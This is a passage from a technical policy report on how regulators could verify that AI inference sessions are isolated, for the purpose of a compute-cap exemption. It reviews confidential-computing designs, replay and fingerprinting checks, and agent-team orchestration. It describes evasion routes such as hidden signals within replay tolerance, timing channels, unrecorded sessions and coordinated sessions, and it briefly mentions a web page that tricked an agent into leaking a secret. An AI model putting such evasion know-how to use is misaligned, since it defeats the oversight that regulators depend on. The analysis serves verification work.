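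Zero data retention also leaves out much of what an exemption requires. A service could delete two conversations as soon as they end and still let data pass from one to the other while both are open.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules about who can share a cache. These rules describe how the services are configured, which is more specific than a promise of privacy, so an outsider with two accounts can test them.

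Apple commissions an audit of Private Cloud Compute and publishes a new report every quarter, covering the previous 12 months. The auditor examines how Apple prepares, checks and protects the servers, but gives no assurance about the AI services that run on them. A clean report would therefore be weak evidence that sessions are kept separate.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's devices handle simple AI requests themselves and send harder ones to Private Cloud Compute. The model has to read a request in unencrypted form to answer it, so Apple can't use end-to-end encryption, which would hide the text from the server. Apple instead set five requirements for the servers:

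- Stateless computation: the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical measures enforce the protections, without relying on outside equipment such as the load balancers that distribute requests.
- No privileged access: Apple's staff have no way around the protections while a server is running, even in an emergency.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one person's data without trying to break into the whole system.
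- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check the guarantees, and can confirm that the software they examined is the software in use.

To make the servers stateless, Apple's software deletes a request's data once it has sent the reply. Each restart creates new encryption keys for the server's data storage, so anything left there becomes unreadable. The software also periodically replaces the areas of memory used for user data, in case an error left something behind.

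Apple's requirement that its service keep no data between requests is close to Lampson's idea of a program that keeps no memory between calls. It prevents one session from leaving information for a later one. Apple also requires that nobody but the user can see the data, so one person's session cannot read another's text. But neither requirement prevents requests that a server handles at the same time from affecting each other in weaker ways, such as causing a longer wait or a rounding difference.

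### How a phone checks the server

Apple enforces its guarantees through attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. The process has four steps:

1. The server's security hardware computes a hash of each piece of software that the server is allowed to run.
2. The server provides a signed statement with these hashes and its public encryption key.
3. The user's device checks that the server has a valid certificate and that the hashes match a release in a public log.
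4. If they do, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. If they don't, it sends them nothing.

Apple can add software releases to its public log but can't remove one without detection. It could still write a release that copies users' data, but devices would reject it unless Apple listed it in the log, where researchers might notice it. They might not notice immediately, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a release to publish the software. A regulator granting an exemption could ask to see the software before it goes into use.

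Apple also hides who sent each request. A device gets a single-use credential through a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it. The server can confirm that the token is valid but can't link it to a device, and a relay run by another company removes the device's internet address. The device encrypts the request for only a few servers, which a load balancer picks without information identifying the user. Someone who broke into one server would see a small share of all requests and couldn't direct a chosen person's requests to it. The same anonymity would make it harder to notice one customer running many coordinated sessions.

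### Moving the design to Google's data centers

Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's chips, so it was weak evidence about services that run on Nvidia hardware. In June 2026, Apple announced it would run the service's most demanding requests, including complex reasoning and tasks that use other software, on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the same five requirements but changes how the system meets them.

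Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system and has to approve all the software. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or careless company isn't enough to defeat it. Requests share the inference software, but the system replaces it after a short time.

The protections weren't all in place at launch. Apple wrote that the system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the system was still in preview, that Apple's own servers were running alongside it, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. A regulator would need a dated list of the protections in use, because a published design may describe a system that is only partly built.

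### Google's system and the NCC Group review

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips (TPUs) for features on phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the system discards user data when a session ends, gives administrators no access to that data and uses outside relays to hide internet addresses. Google also says the underlying infrastructure can serve millions of queries per second, which suggests that these protections could work in a mass service.

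Google hired the security company NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute system. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on it between April and September 2025. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), lists 11 problems, of which three were rated medium risk and none higher.

The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD hardware protection that several of the servers depend on. In some areas, the consultants had to rely on what Google told or showed them. They watched on a shared screen as Google crashed three programs to show that no copy of the memory was saved. They couldn't confirm Google's claim that only those three programs handle raw user data. They looked at more than 370 connections to other Google services only briefly and with limited background information.

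One medium-risk finding was a timing side channel. A phone proves to one server that it is genuine, then sends its request to another through a relay. The two steps aren't supposed to be linkable to the same phone, but someone inside Google who could see when each happened might match them, especially if few other people were using the system. Anderson and colleagues rated this hard to exploit but considered timing attacks the most prominent remaining risk to privacy, because a lone insider might carry one out with little chance of detection. Google replied that the risk is theoretical and that traffic from many users hides the pattern. The consultants understood that a fix was in development.

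This side channel links a person to a request, whereas an exemption depends on links between sessions. The findings closest to that concern were about attackers who could use up a server's memory or another user's quota. Under strict noninterference, such attacks would count as one user influencing another, but NCC Group treated them as a threat to the service's availability.

The review also found that only Google, and auditors it lets in, could check whether parts of the system had been compromised. Google published hashes of its software, which can confirm that two copies are identical but don't show what the software does. It planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. These limits on outside checking are a bigger drawback for the public than for a regulator, who could demand access by law.

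Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against dishonest employees, but that Google as a whole could still choose to expose users' data. For example, its central authorization system could approve an altered server. They saw no practical way to remove this power, because Google also builds the chips, and methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for AI models.

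### What Meta and others offer

Meta comes closest to promising session isolation with Private Processing, a system that summarizes messages and suggests wording for WhatsApp users. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says that the program receiving requests has no access to a database and doesn't write requests to storage. The software running the model has its persistent KV cache turned off, so cached results last only as long as the request. In a longer conversation, the phone resends the earlier messages each time.

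Meta concludes that each request is "completely independent of another request". This claim is stronger than these settings justify. The model runs on vLLM, which normally batches requests, so they could still affect one another through rounding and delays unless Meta has taken further steps.

Turning off the cache would add a modest amount of computation, about 13% in the hypothetical service described earlier. In a conversation where each of ten turns adds 500 tokens, the model has to process 22,500 tokens of earlier text again. With 70 billion weights, this takes about 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP, compared with 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP for the ten replies.

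Meta records its software in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, and promises to release the programs to eligible researchers. It keeps the models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model) private. This secrecy matters for isolation because in some mixture-of-experts models the content of one request can affect another. An inspector may not be able to tell from the serving program alone whether the model is one of these, and so would also need to see the model's design.

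Other companies are working on similar protection. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service meant to hide prompts and replies even from the company operating the servers. A paper on private inference by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs distinguishes between the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, points out that the same hardware can keep a model's weights encrypted outside the protected area, which makes them harder to steal. AI developers therefore have a reason to adopt this hardware even if their customers don't ask for more privacy.

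### What attestation proves

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip signed a statement identifying particular software, but not that the software keeps sessions apart. A provider could publish a program that copies every customer's text into everyone else's session, and the attestation would still be valid.

Someone therefore has to examine the program or prove that it keeps replies independent, as Qin and colleagues did for Vosti. Attestation could then show that a server is running the proven version. The proof and the attestation together would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

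Software also changes often. Meta releases a new base system every week, so an annual audit of one version would miss about 51 others. A public log records every version, but an expert still has to examine each one, or at least what has changed.

Attestation can also miss files that affect how a program behaves. In 2026, a researcher at the security company Sentry described such a gap in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which meant that an altered server could look the same as a clean one, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. The researcher redirected records about requests, including their length and response times, to an outside computer. All the testing took place in Apple's research environment, and Apple has fixed the flaw.

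Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) credits the discovery of the flaw to Apple's research tools, and Apple paid a $150,000 reward. That is a good argument for publishing the software. The flaw also shows that a regulator should ask for a list of everything that can change a server's behavior and check that attestation covers all of it.

### Whether the hardware deserves trust

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. The security company Trail of Bits published its commentary *PCC* in the week of Apple's 2024 announcement, before the software was available, so it relied only on the announcement. *PCC* calls the design excellent but notes that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so users have to trust Apple to vouch for its own machines. Apple later decided to involve at least two independent manufacturers, which partly answers this criticism, but only for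 the servers in Google's data centers.

Researchers at Trail of Bits found a flaw in some GPUs, including Apple's M2, that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory. An attacker sharing a GPU with someone else could use the flaw to read a language model's replies to that person. Neither deleting files nor encrypting network traffic would stop this, so an inspection of session isolation would have to cover how the GPU clears its memory between requests.

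The third criticism was that Apple hadn't said whether it might use the system for training, which would mean the service was no longer stateless. To address this, an exemption could require the provider to disclose any training on customers' conversations.

Meta acknowledges that the memory of the Nvidia GPUs it uses isn't encrypted, and neither are the links between GPUs when a model needs several. Someone with physical access and the right equipment might be able to read data from either. Meta considers this difficult because of the chips' packaging and speed, and because nobody currently sells equipment for tapping the links. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links. AMD, whose processors Meta also uses, doesn't claim to protect against some side-channel attacks. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026), Portnoy and Klosowski of the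 digital rights group EFF question whether protected hardware on a company's servers solves the privacy problem.

These weaknesses matter more for a cap than for privacy. A thief would first have to get into the data center, while a provider trying to evade a cap would already own the machines and employ the people who maintain them. If the provider extracted a chip's signing key, it could produce convincing attestations for software the chip wasn't running.

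Apple already takes some precautions that a regulator could adopt. It photographs the components of each server in high resolution, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several teams check it again while an outside observer monitors them. If a provider sought an exemption, the regulator could choose that observer.

### What carries over to an exemption

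The privacy guarantees are designed for users who want to keep their data to themselves. An exemption also has to work when two customers want their sessions to cooperate, and in that case some of the protections lose their value or become obstacles.

| Property | Use for an isolation exemption |
|---|---|
| Listed and attested software | Useful if it covers every server in the exempt service |
| No administrator access | Useful, because staff can't quietly connect sessions |
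| Limits on where servers can send data | Useful, because they close routes between sessions |
| No data kept after the reply | Partly useful, because sessions running at the same time could still interact |
| Checks by the user's device | Little use against customers who want to cooperate |
| Random choice of server | Little use for the same reason |
| Anonymous requests | Unhelpful, because the provider can't tell which sessions belong together |

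The device's check protects people because they don't want to send private data to an unlisted server. A customer trying to evade the cap wouldn't mind doing so. A provider could run an honest, attested service for the public and a second set of servers with different software for a few large customers. Every attestation from the public service would still be valid. The regulator would therefore need an inventory of the provider's AI chips and would have to check the servers itself.

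Random assignment doesn't stop customers from cooperating either. Suppose a service has 10,000 servers and assigns each session to one at random. An attacker trying to reach a particular person's server has a 1 in 10,000 chance with each attempt. But if two cooperating customers each open 100 sessions, there is a 63% chance that at least one session from each lands on the same server. The two customers could then try to signal each other through timing or leftover memory.

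Deletion poses a different problem, because a regulator can't replay a request without a record of it. The provider could keep encrypted records of a small random sample of requests, but then it could no longer promise to keep no data.

### Products that link sessions on purpose

Some features exist to carry information between sessions, so an isolation guarantee can't cover them. They include chat memory, saved conversations that later sessions can search, and shared workspaces where several people's sessions read the same files.

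Data can be hidden from the provider and still be available to a later session. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta was extending Private Processing to its AI glasses, and that the new version protects personal data in storage as well as during a task.

Losing the exemption would rarely matter to an individual. If someone has five average sessions open in the hypothetical service and they all share a memory, together they use 1.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1/80,000 of Aguirre's cap. It could matter to a large organization. If 50,000 employees each had one session open and all the sessions shared a memory, together they would use 1.25 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is an eighth of the cap but above both the reporting threshold and the safe harbor limit. The provider could avoid this by giving each team a separate memory, as long as the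 teams' sessions had no other way to exchange information.

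## Inspection methods: how a regulator could check a claim of isolation

A provider can change its software the day after an audit, so a regulator needs ways to check how a service actually runs. Most research on this kind of checking concerns a harder case, in which rival countries each want proof that the other is keeping an agreement on AI. The methods were not designed to check session isolation, but some could be adapted to do so.

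### What an inspector has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that an inspector has to check:

- The company produced its declared models and outputs in the way it describes.
- Those models, outputs and code comply with the rule.
- The declared work accounts for all the computing in the company's known data centers.
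- The company has no hidden data centers.

A provider that wants to cheat will do so on whichever claim is hardest to check, so one weak check can undermine the whole inspection. An isolation exemption would require each session's output to depend only on that session's inputs. A provider could meet this requirement in every session it declares and still run a large group of linked sessions that it never declares.

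Baker and colleagues draw on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of checking. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. The technical layers need substantial research before they could withstand someone determined to cheat. The non-technical layers could start with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

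To protect whistleblowers, the company could regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control. If all the visits last the same amount of time, managers can't tell who reported something. This would probably work better for monitoring large training projects, which involve hundreds of people, than for checking isolation, since a few engineers could add a hidden link between sessions.

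### Repeating declared work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check declared work by repeating some of it. The operator of a data center keeps a record of what its chips have done, detailed enough to repeat any piece of work. The inspectors choose some pieces, and a data center that both sides trust runs them again. That data center only has to report whether the results match, so the inspectors need not see the model or the data. This is still a proposal, and the paper calls the jointly trusted computing it requires "a tall order".

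The inspectors would then compare the confirmed work with the total the chips could have done. If too little capacity is left over for a violation, the operator passes. This comparison is difficult for a chatbot service because its chips rarely run at full speed and its idle capacity changes by the hour. In the hypothetical service described earlier, which computes at 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, an unexplained 5% would be 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is a quarter of Aguirre's cap and 25 times his reporting threshold.

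### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

Another proposal from Scher and Thiergart would need no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data center into pods of, for example, 128 H100 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Existing network equipment could do this with minor changes, and inspectors could use visits and cameras to check that nobody had added a cable.

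Limiting each pod's bandwidth is meant to prevent large training runs while still allowing inference. Training Llama 3.1 405B requires pods to exchange corrections to the model's weights at about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the text for inference takes at most 85 kilobytes per second. Scher and Thiergart assume that better training methods could cut the training rate 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. Their illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second) would still make such training about 100 times slower. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so the operator would briefly get a fast connection about every 48 hours.

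This limit is much too loose to isolate sessions that communicate in text. One megabit per second could carry the full uncompressed output of 1,250 sessions, at 800 bits per second each. In the hypothetical service, a copy of the model occupies about one pod and handles 400 sessions. Their replies would use less than a third of the limit, and the rest could carry hidden messages to other pods. The limit also wouldn't restrict communication between sessions in the same pod.

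Under this limit, copies of a model in different pods could send each other text but could share very little of their internal calculations. Between two layers of Llama 3.1 405B, each token is represented by 16,384 16-bit numbers, so the connection could carry only about four tokens per second in this form.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that computes a hash of all data entering or leaving a data center. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Any change to the data would change its hash, so the operator can't rewrite its records afterwards.

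The gateway also makes it harder to hide messages in the traffic. It overwrites unused packet fields and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it needs, and passive splitters in the optical fibers let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second and expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. A data center would need far more capacity, because a single connection at its edge typically carries 100 gigabits per second.

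The proposed gateway sits at the edge of the data center, so it would miss data that passes between two sessions inside the center. It could still help test isolation by keeping a fixed record of what each session received and sent.

### Checking replies that don't repeat exactly

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check replies despite the differences that rounding causes between runs. The released code works with vLLM.

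Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on how the software makes its random choices. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓ_i. The software adds a random number g_i, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

If the checker knows the seed that produced the random numbers, it can generate the same ones. Any remaining difference in the totals comes from the scores. The checker measures how far the provider's token falls below its own first choice:

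δ = z_best − z_claimed

In the earlier email example, suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "Glad" and 7.30 for "Pleased". If the provider's reply begins with "Pleased", the difference is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the reply begins with a word whose total is 4.20, the difference is 3.11, and something other than rounding probably affected the choice.

The checker can process a finished reply all at once, as if it were a prompt, which is often three to five times faster than generating it. In tests on three models with up to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could detect almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output whether a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits each. Detecting a less precise KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

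Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault resembling a leak between sessions. For 1% of tokens, the fault ignored the scores and chose at random between the top two. Token-DiFR detected it on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-30B, the standard version missed it when the honest results came from different types of chips, but versions that gave more weight to rare large differences worked well. Someone who deliberately chose between the top two tokens once in every 100 could send one bit each time, or about half a bit per second in a session generating 48 tokens per second.

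The method requires the model's weights, the seeds and the exact procedure for choosing tokens, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models, but a regulator could demand all three. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

An alternative to Token-DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's internal calculations. In tests, it detected four-bit quantization from two tokens, but it can't show that the model generated the text. A provider could insert any text, run the model on it and produce a valid record. Token-DiFR is therefore more useful for detecting whether another session influenced a reply.

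### A replay test for isolation

These methods could be combined into a test of isolation. None of the papers proposes the following test, and nobody has tried it:

1. For each session, the provider records the inputs, the replies, the random seed and the versions of the model and software.
2. The provider sends the regulator a hash of each record as soon as the session ends. A gateway like the one that Cankaya and colleagues propose could confirm that the records match the real traffic.
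3. The regulator then picks sessions at random.
4. Trusted machines run each chosen session alone, starting with an empty cache and using only its recorded inputs.
5. The regulator compares the new replies with the recorded ones.

Replaying session B alone supplies the comparison that noninterference requires and an ordinary log lacks, though only for that one history.

If the replies match, nothing outside the recorded inputs changed B's words on that occasion. This rules out leaks that would have changed at least one word, such as hidden text from another session, a reused answer or a choice of experts that depended on other people's requests. The table shows how the test would handle specific cases.

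| What happened in the service | Result of replaying B alone |
|---|---|
| The software secretly added A's contract to B's prompt | Mismatch if it changed any word |
| B received a stored answer to A's similar question | Mismatch, unless the model would have written the same answer |
| Rounding in a shared batch changed a word | Mismatch, or a small difference within the tolerance |
| B read a file that A had saved, and the record includes it | Match |
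| A customer copied A's answer into B's prompt | Match |
| A's long request delayed B's reply | Match |
| The provider ran a session without recording it | No test |

The record has to include the source of each input so that the regulator can count two sessions together when one wrote a file that the other received. If the record lists the shared file only as text that session B received, the replay will match perfectly even though session A wrote the file. The provider knows the source of its own files and memories, but not where a customer got the text of a prompt.

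The test would also miss signals in the timing of replies. A gateway that releases packets every 10 milliseconds could hide very small delays, but not the 68-millisecond differences that Sun and Xiao measured. Comparing the reported number of cached tokens would help detect another channel, the reuse of cached text. When B runs alone, it can only reuse its own text, so a higher number in the original record would suggest that it had reused someone else's. The regulator would first have to rule out reuse from earlier sessions by the same customer.

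Unrecorded sessions are a more basic problem. To find them, a regulator would need the chip inventory mentioned earlier and an estimate of the work those chips did.

### How many sessions to check

If a fraction p of the records would fail and the regulator checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of records are false and the regulator checks 3,200 records. The chance that none of the checked records is false is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the regulator has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The result doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a service with a billion sessions needs no more checks than one with a million.

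In the hypothetical service, 400,000 average sessions could together reach the cap. They make up 20% of all sessions, so 14 checks would give the regulator a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. For the same chance of picking one from a group of 4,000, enough to reach the reporting threshold, the regulator would need about 1,500 checks. These figures assume that every session in the group would fail. If only one in ten did, the regulator would need roughly ten times as many checks. If the sessions communicated only through their ordinary inputs, all of them would pass, however many the regulator checked.

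Picking sessions with equal probability is risky because some sessions use far more compute than others. Suppose ten linked sessions run at 10^19 FLOP/s each. Together they reach the cap, but 3,200 checks among 2 million sessions would have only a 1.6% chance of finding one of them. If the regulator chose sessions in proportion to their compute, these ten would account for 20% of the draws. The exemption should therefore require sampling in proportion to compute.

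Replaying ordinary replies takes little compute. At 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per reply, 3,200 replies take 8 × 10^18 FLOP, which the whole service uses in about a sixtieth of a second. Very large sessions would take more compute, but a checker could test random parts of them, using the recorded text up to each part as the prompt.

A mismatch does not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks if doubts remain. In a replay test, the first step could be to rerun the session with its original batch. If the rerun produces the recorded reply, something in the batch affected it, perhaps only rounding. If it doesn't, the record may be incomplete or false.

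### Why deterministic serving makes the test stronger

With batch-invariant software, the regulator can expect an exact match and investigate every difference. Otherwise, the regulator has to tolerate small differences, which causes two problems.

One problem is false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well their method worked at a false-alarm rate of up to 1%. If the regulator accepted that rate for each session, 3,200 checks would produce about 32 false alarms. If 0.1% of the sessions were linked, the sample would contain only about three of them. Combining results from many sessions reduces the noise, but the result then applies to the group and doesn't identify which session was affected.

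A provider could also hide a signal within the tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from another team's experiments that replies can still carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token after a replay check. At 48 tokens per second, that is 4.8 bits per second for each session, almost five times the Orange Book's acceptable rate for most settings. If 400,000 sessions used this channel, together they could pass on 240 kilobytes per second.

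Baker and colleagues suggest replaying the whole batch as another way to get repeatable results. This works for checking that a provider used the declared model, but not for testing isolation, because every other session in the batch would have the same influence the second time. Batch-invariant software avoids this problem, and so does integer arithmetic, as long as the model's choice of experts doesn't depend on the batch.

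Batch-invariant software may now slow models down less than it used to. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek released such software for its V4 model in April 2026, with a "supposedly minimal" loss of speed. V4 is a large mixture-of-experts model in commercial use, whereas Vosti's proof covers only smaller models without that design. If other providers can match DeepSeek's result, regulators could reasonably require exact replay as a condition of the exemption.

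### When the records no longer exist

The most private AI services delete the text needed for a replay. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data for a month would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it, but stored conversations can leak, and keeping them would break the providers' promises.

As a compromise, the provider could keep only a small sample of replies. The hypothetical service sends about 17 billion replies a day, so checking 3,200 of them would mean keeping one in 5.4 million. The provider would send the regulator hashes of all its finished replies, the regulator would choose which replies to keep, and the provider would delete the rest.

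The regulator should choose sessions at random after the hashes arrive, and the provider should keep the full records until the choice is made, perhaps for a few minutes. If the regulator chose sessions while they were still running, the provider could change how it handled them. Baker and colleagues warn that if the hash itself decided which records to keep, a provider could make tiny changes to a record until its hash fell outside the sample.

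Customers could also keep their own records. This suits large businesses, which often log their AI use anyway. The regulator could use the provider's hashes to check that a customer's copy is genuine. A customer trying to evade the cap might claim to have lost the records, so the rule could count all of that customer's sessions together unless the customer produces them. Individuals use far too little compute to matter, so they wouldn't need to keep records. The provider would still have to make sure that thousands of small accounts didn't belong to one person.

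A third option is to replay the session inside protected hardware and release only the result. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a working prototype that shows how a provider could do this openly. CORDE keeps a user's data inside a trusted execution environment. Before any of the data leaves, CORDE records the exact contents, recipient and reason in a log the user can read. A separate protected system holds the log, and users can detect if the provider deletes an entry or shows them a different log.

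In one demonstration, a malicious web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret. The log showed what had happened. A second agent then examined the conversation inside the protected system and gave the provider a report that left out the secret. A replay test could work the same way, reporting only whether the replies matched. In a test of agents that frequently call other software, recording each disclosure added 0.44% to the time per task.

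CORDE doesn't itself prove that sessions are isolated, because its design assumes that the model server processes each request independently, which is what a replay would test. The design also excludes timing. It assumes that providers won't cheat if users could notice, but two customers who want their sessions to cooperate would have no reason to complain, so the regulator would need its own access to the test results.

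In principle, the provider could avoid storing text by attaching to each reply a mathematical proof that it came from the declared model and inputs, but current methods are much too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, so a reply of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

A regulator could begin without any of these by opening ordinary accounts and keeping its own records. The provider would supply the seeds afterwards, and the regulator would replay the sessions without putting anyone else's privacy at risk. The provider might recognize the test accounts, as with outside cache tests, so this method could supplement a random sample of real sessions but not replace it.

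Replaying a small random sample of real sessions in protected hardware seems the most practical way to check them. The provider would have to tell users that an automated check may briefly keep a tiny share of conversations. Letting people opt out would spoil the test, because anyone trying to evade the cap would opt out.

### A domestic regulator and a treaty inspector

Which of these methods would work depends on who is inspecting whom. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while it is running, and found that 15 have a technical basis in today's commercial products. They include counting tokens, identifying customers and limiting the rate of requests. None of the 20 tests whether sessions are isolated.

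Ansari also rated each method against different adversaries. Nine were adequate against a company that runs AI models for others and has few resources, two against one with moderate resources, and none against a state. Three gave partial protection against a state: attestation, signed records of an agent's tool use, and rate limits. The other 17 were inadequate, mostly because a state can run models on its own machines, outside the platforms that apply the controls. These ratings are largely one person's judgment, though a second rater checked seven of the technical readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

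A domestic regulator could have legal powers to enter data centers, read source code, question staff and punish false records. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. The regulator could install its own logging equipment and put the replay machines in the provider's building, so that the model's weights never left the building. The provider would also risk losing its business if an employee reported a violation.

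A treaty inspector would have much less to work with. The inspected state controls the buildings, the staff and perhaps the makers of the chips, and it may regard its model weights as military secrets. It would also worry that the inspector's equipment might be used to spy on it. The international proposals therefore need jointly trusted data centers and gateways that both sides can watch.

A domestic regulator could start by trying the replay test with providers that already run deterministic software. Rival states would find it hard, for now, to trust an exemption that depends on inspecting software. A treaty would do better to limit the number of chips in each data center or the bandwidth between them, even though this would also affect services whose sessions really are separate.

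## Agent teams: isolated sessions coordinated from outside the service

A customer could use many sessions as parts of one large project even if every session matched its record exactly in a replay test. An orchestrator, which can be a person or a program on the customer's own computer, gives each session a piece of the task, pastes the replies into later prompts and combines the results. The provider sees only ordinary requests. This is the strongest objection to an isolation exemption, because better isolation inside the service does nothing to prevent coordination outside it.

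### One task, 400,000 sessions

In an invented example, a customer wants to speed up a slow piece of software. The customer's program opens 400,000 sessions on the hypothetical service described earlier and asks each to try a different approach. After 1,000 seconds, the program times all the versions and pastes the 50 fastest into a final session, which combines their best ideas.

The provider kept all these sessions apart, and each ran at 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, far below Aguirre's cap. But the final session used their outputs, so the final reply's compute causal graph includes all 10^23 FLOP of their work. Over 1,000 seconds, that is 10^20 FLOP/s, exactly the cap. The sessions that missed the shortlist also count, because a faster result from any of them could have changed the reply.

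A regulator would have to adjust the definition before applying it to a task like this. The formula divides compute by the time between two outputs. If the final session had replied once just before receiving the 50 programs and again 10 seconds later, the formula would assign all 10^23 FLOP to those 10 seconds, giving a rate of 10^22 FLOP/s, 20 times the speed of the entire service. The rule should instead divide by the time the work took. It should also explicitly exclude training compute. Otherwise, if the final session used a different model from the others, the other model's training compute would enter the graph along with its results and would no longer cancel out.

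If an engineer studies the 50 programs and writes a new prompt based on what they learned, the earlier work arguably isn't counted, because the graph stops at a significant human change. If the engineer only clicks a button to forward the programs, the earlier work is still counted. An evader could hire people to make small edits, so the law would need a test for which changes are significant. It could, for example, ignore human edits whenever results pass between sessions faster than a person could read them.

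### Choosing the best attempt

The customer could skip the final session and use the fastest version. In this method, called best-of-N sampling, N sessions work separately on the same task and the customer keeps the best result. The sessions don't need to communicate, because the customer compares the results after they finish. The customer only needs a reliable way to score the results, such as a timer for software or a proof checker for mathematics.

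If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − 0.99^N. That is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 460. Where results have graded scores, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give an approximation for a large number of attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

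expected best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N).

The benefit grows slowly. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 increases the second term by only 41%.

When a program picks the winner, the losing attempts stay in Aguirre's graph, like the sessions that missed the shortlist. Human selection may be treated differently. If a developer trains several models and discards some based on human judgment, *Keep the Future Human* does not count the discarded models toward the compute of the one it keeps. If a court applied the same reasoning to attempts at a task, a person could cut the counted compute by 99% by picking the best of 100 answers. A regulator should close this gap, since the person might only be choosing the answer with the highest score.

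### What studies of agent teams have found

Wang and colleagues tested how much communication adds to selection. They gave 12 tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and writing formal proofs, to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. Each agent had 12 hours and could check its score along the way. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams that shared a forum for notes.

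On a task about classifying points in a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 out of 100. The best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. Picking the best of ten therefore accounted for 17 of the 27 points the team gained over a single agent. Communication mattered more on a difficult task in formal mathematics, where the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 and the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. Across all 12 tasks, the ten teams scored 27% higher on average than the 100 separate agents.

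On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat it by 8–30%. A customer could therefore do well with many small groups that never contact each other. Each group's forum could run on the customer's own computers, where the provider couldn't see it.

In the same study, letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score on the network task from 52.0 to 52.7. Using the same number of agent-hours for two agents working together for six hours raised it by 5.4 points. The pair computed twice as fast for half as long, but a speed limit would register the higher speed only if it added their sessions together.

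Other experiments found smaller or less consistent benefits. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents that communicated scored 13% higher than four separate agents on one task at the same cost, but slightly lower on another. On a third task, four separate agents did no better than one.

Teams can also do much worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, team design and task with matched compute. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts. On a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39–70%. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent could complete more than 45% of a task set.

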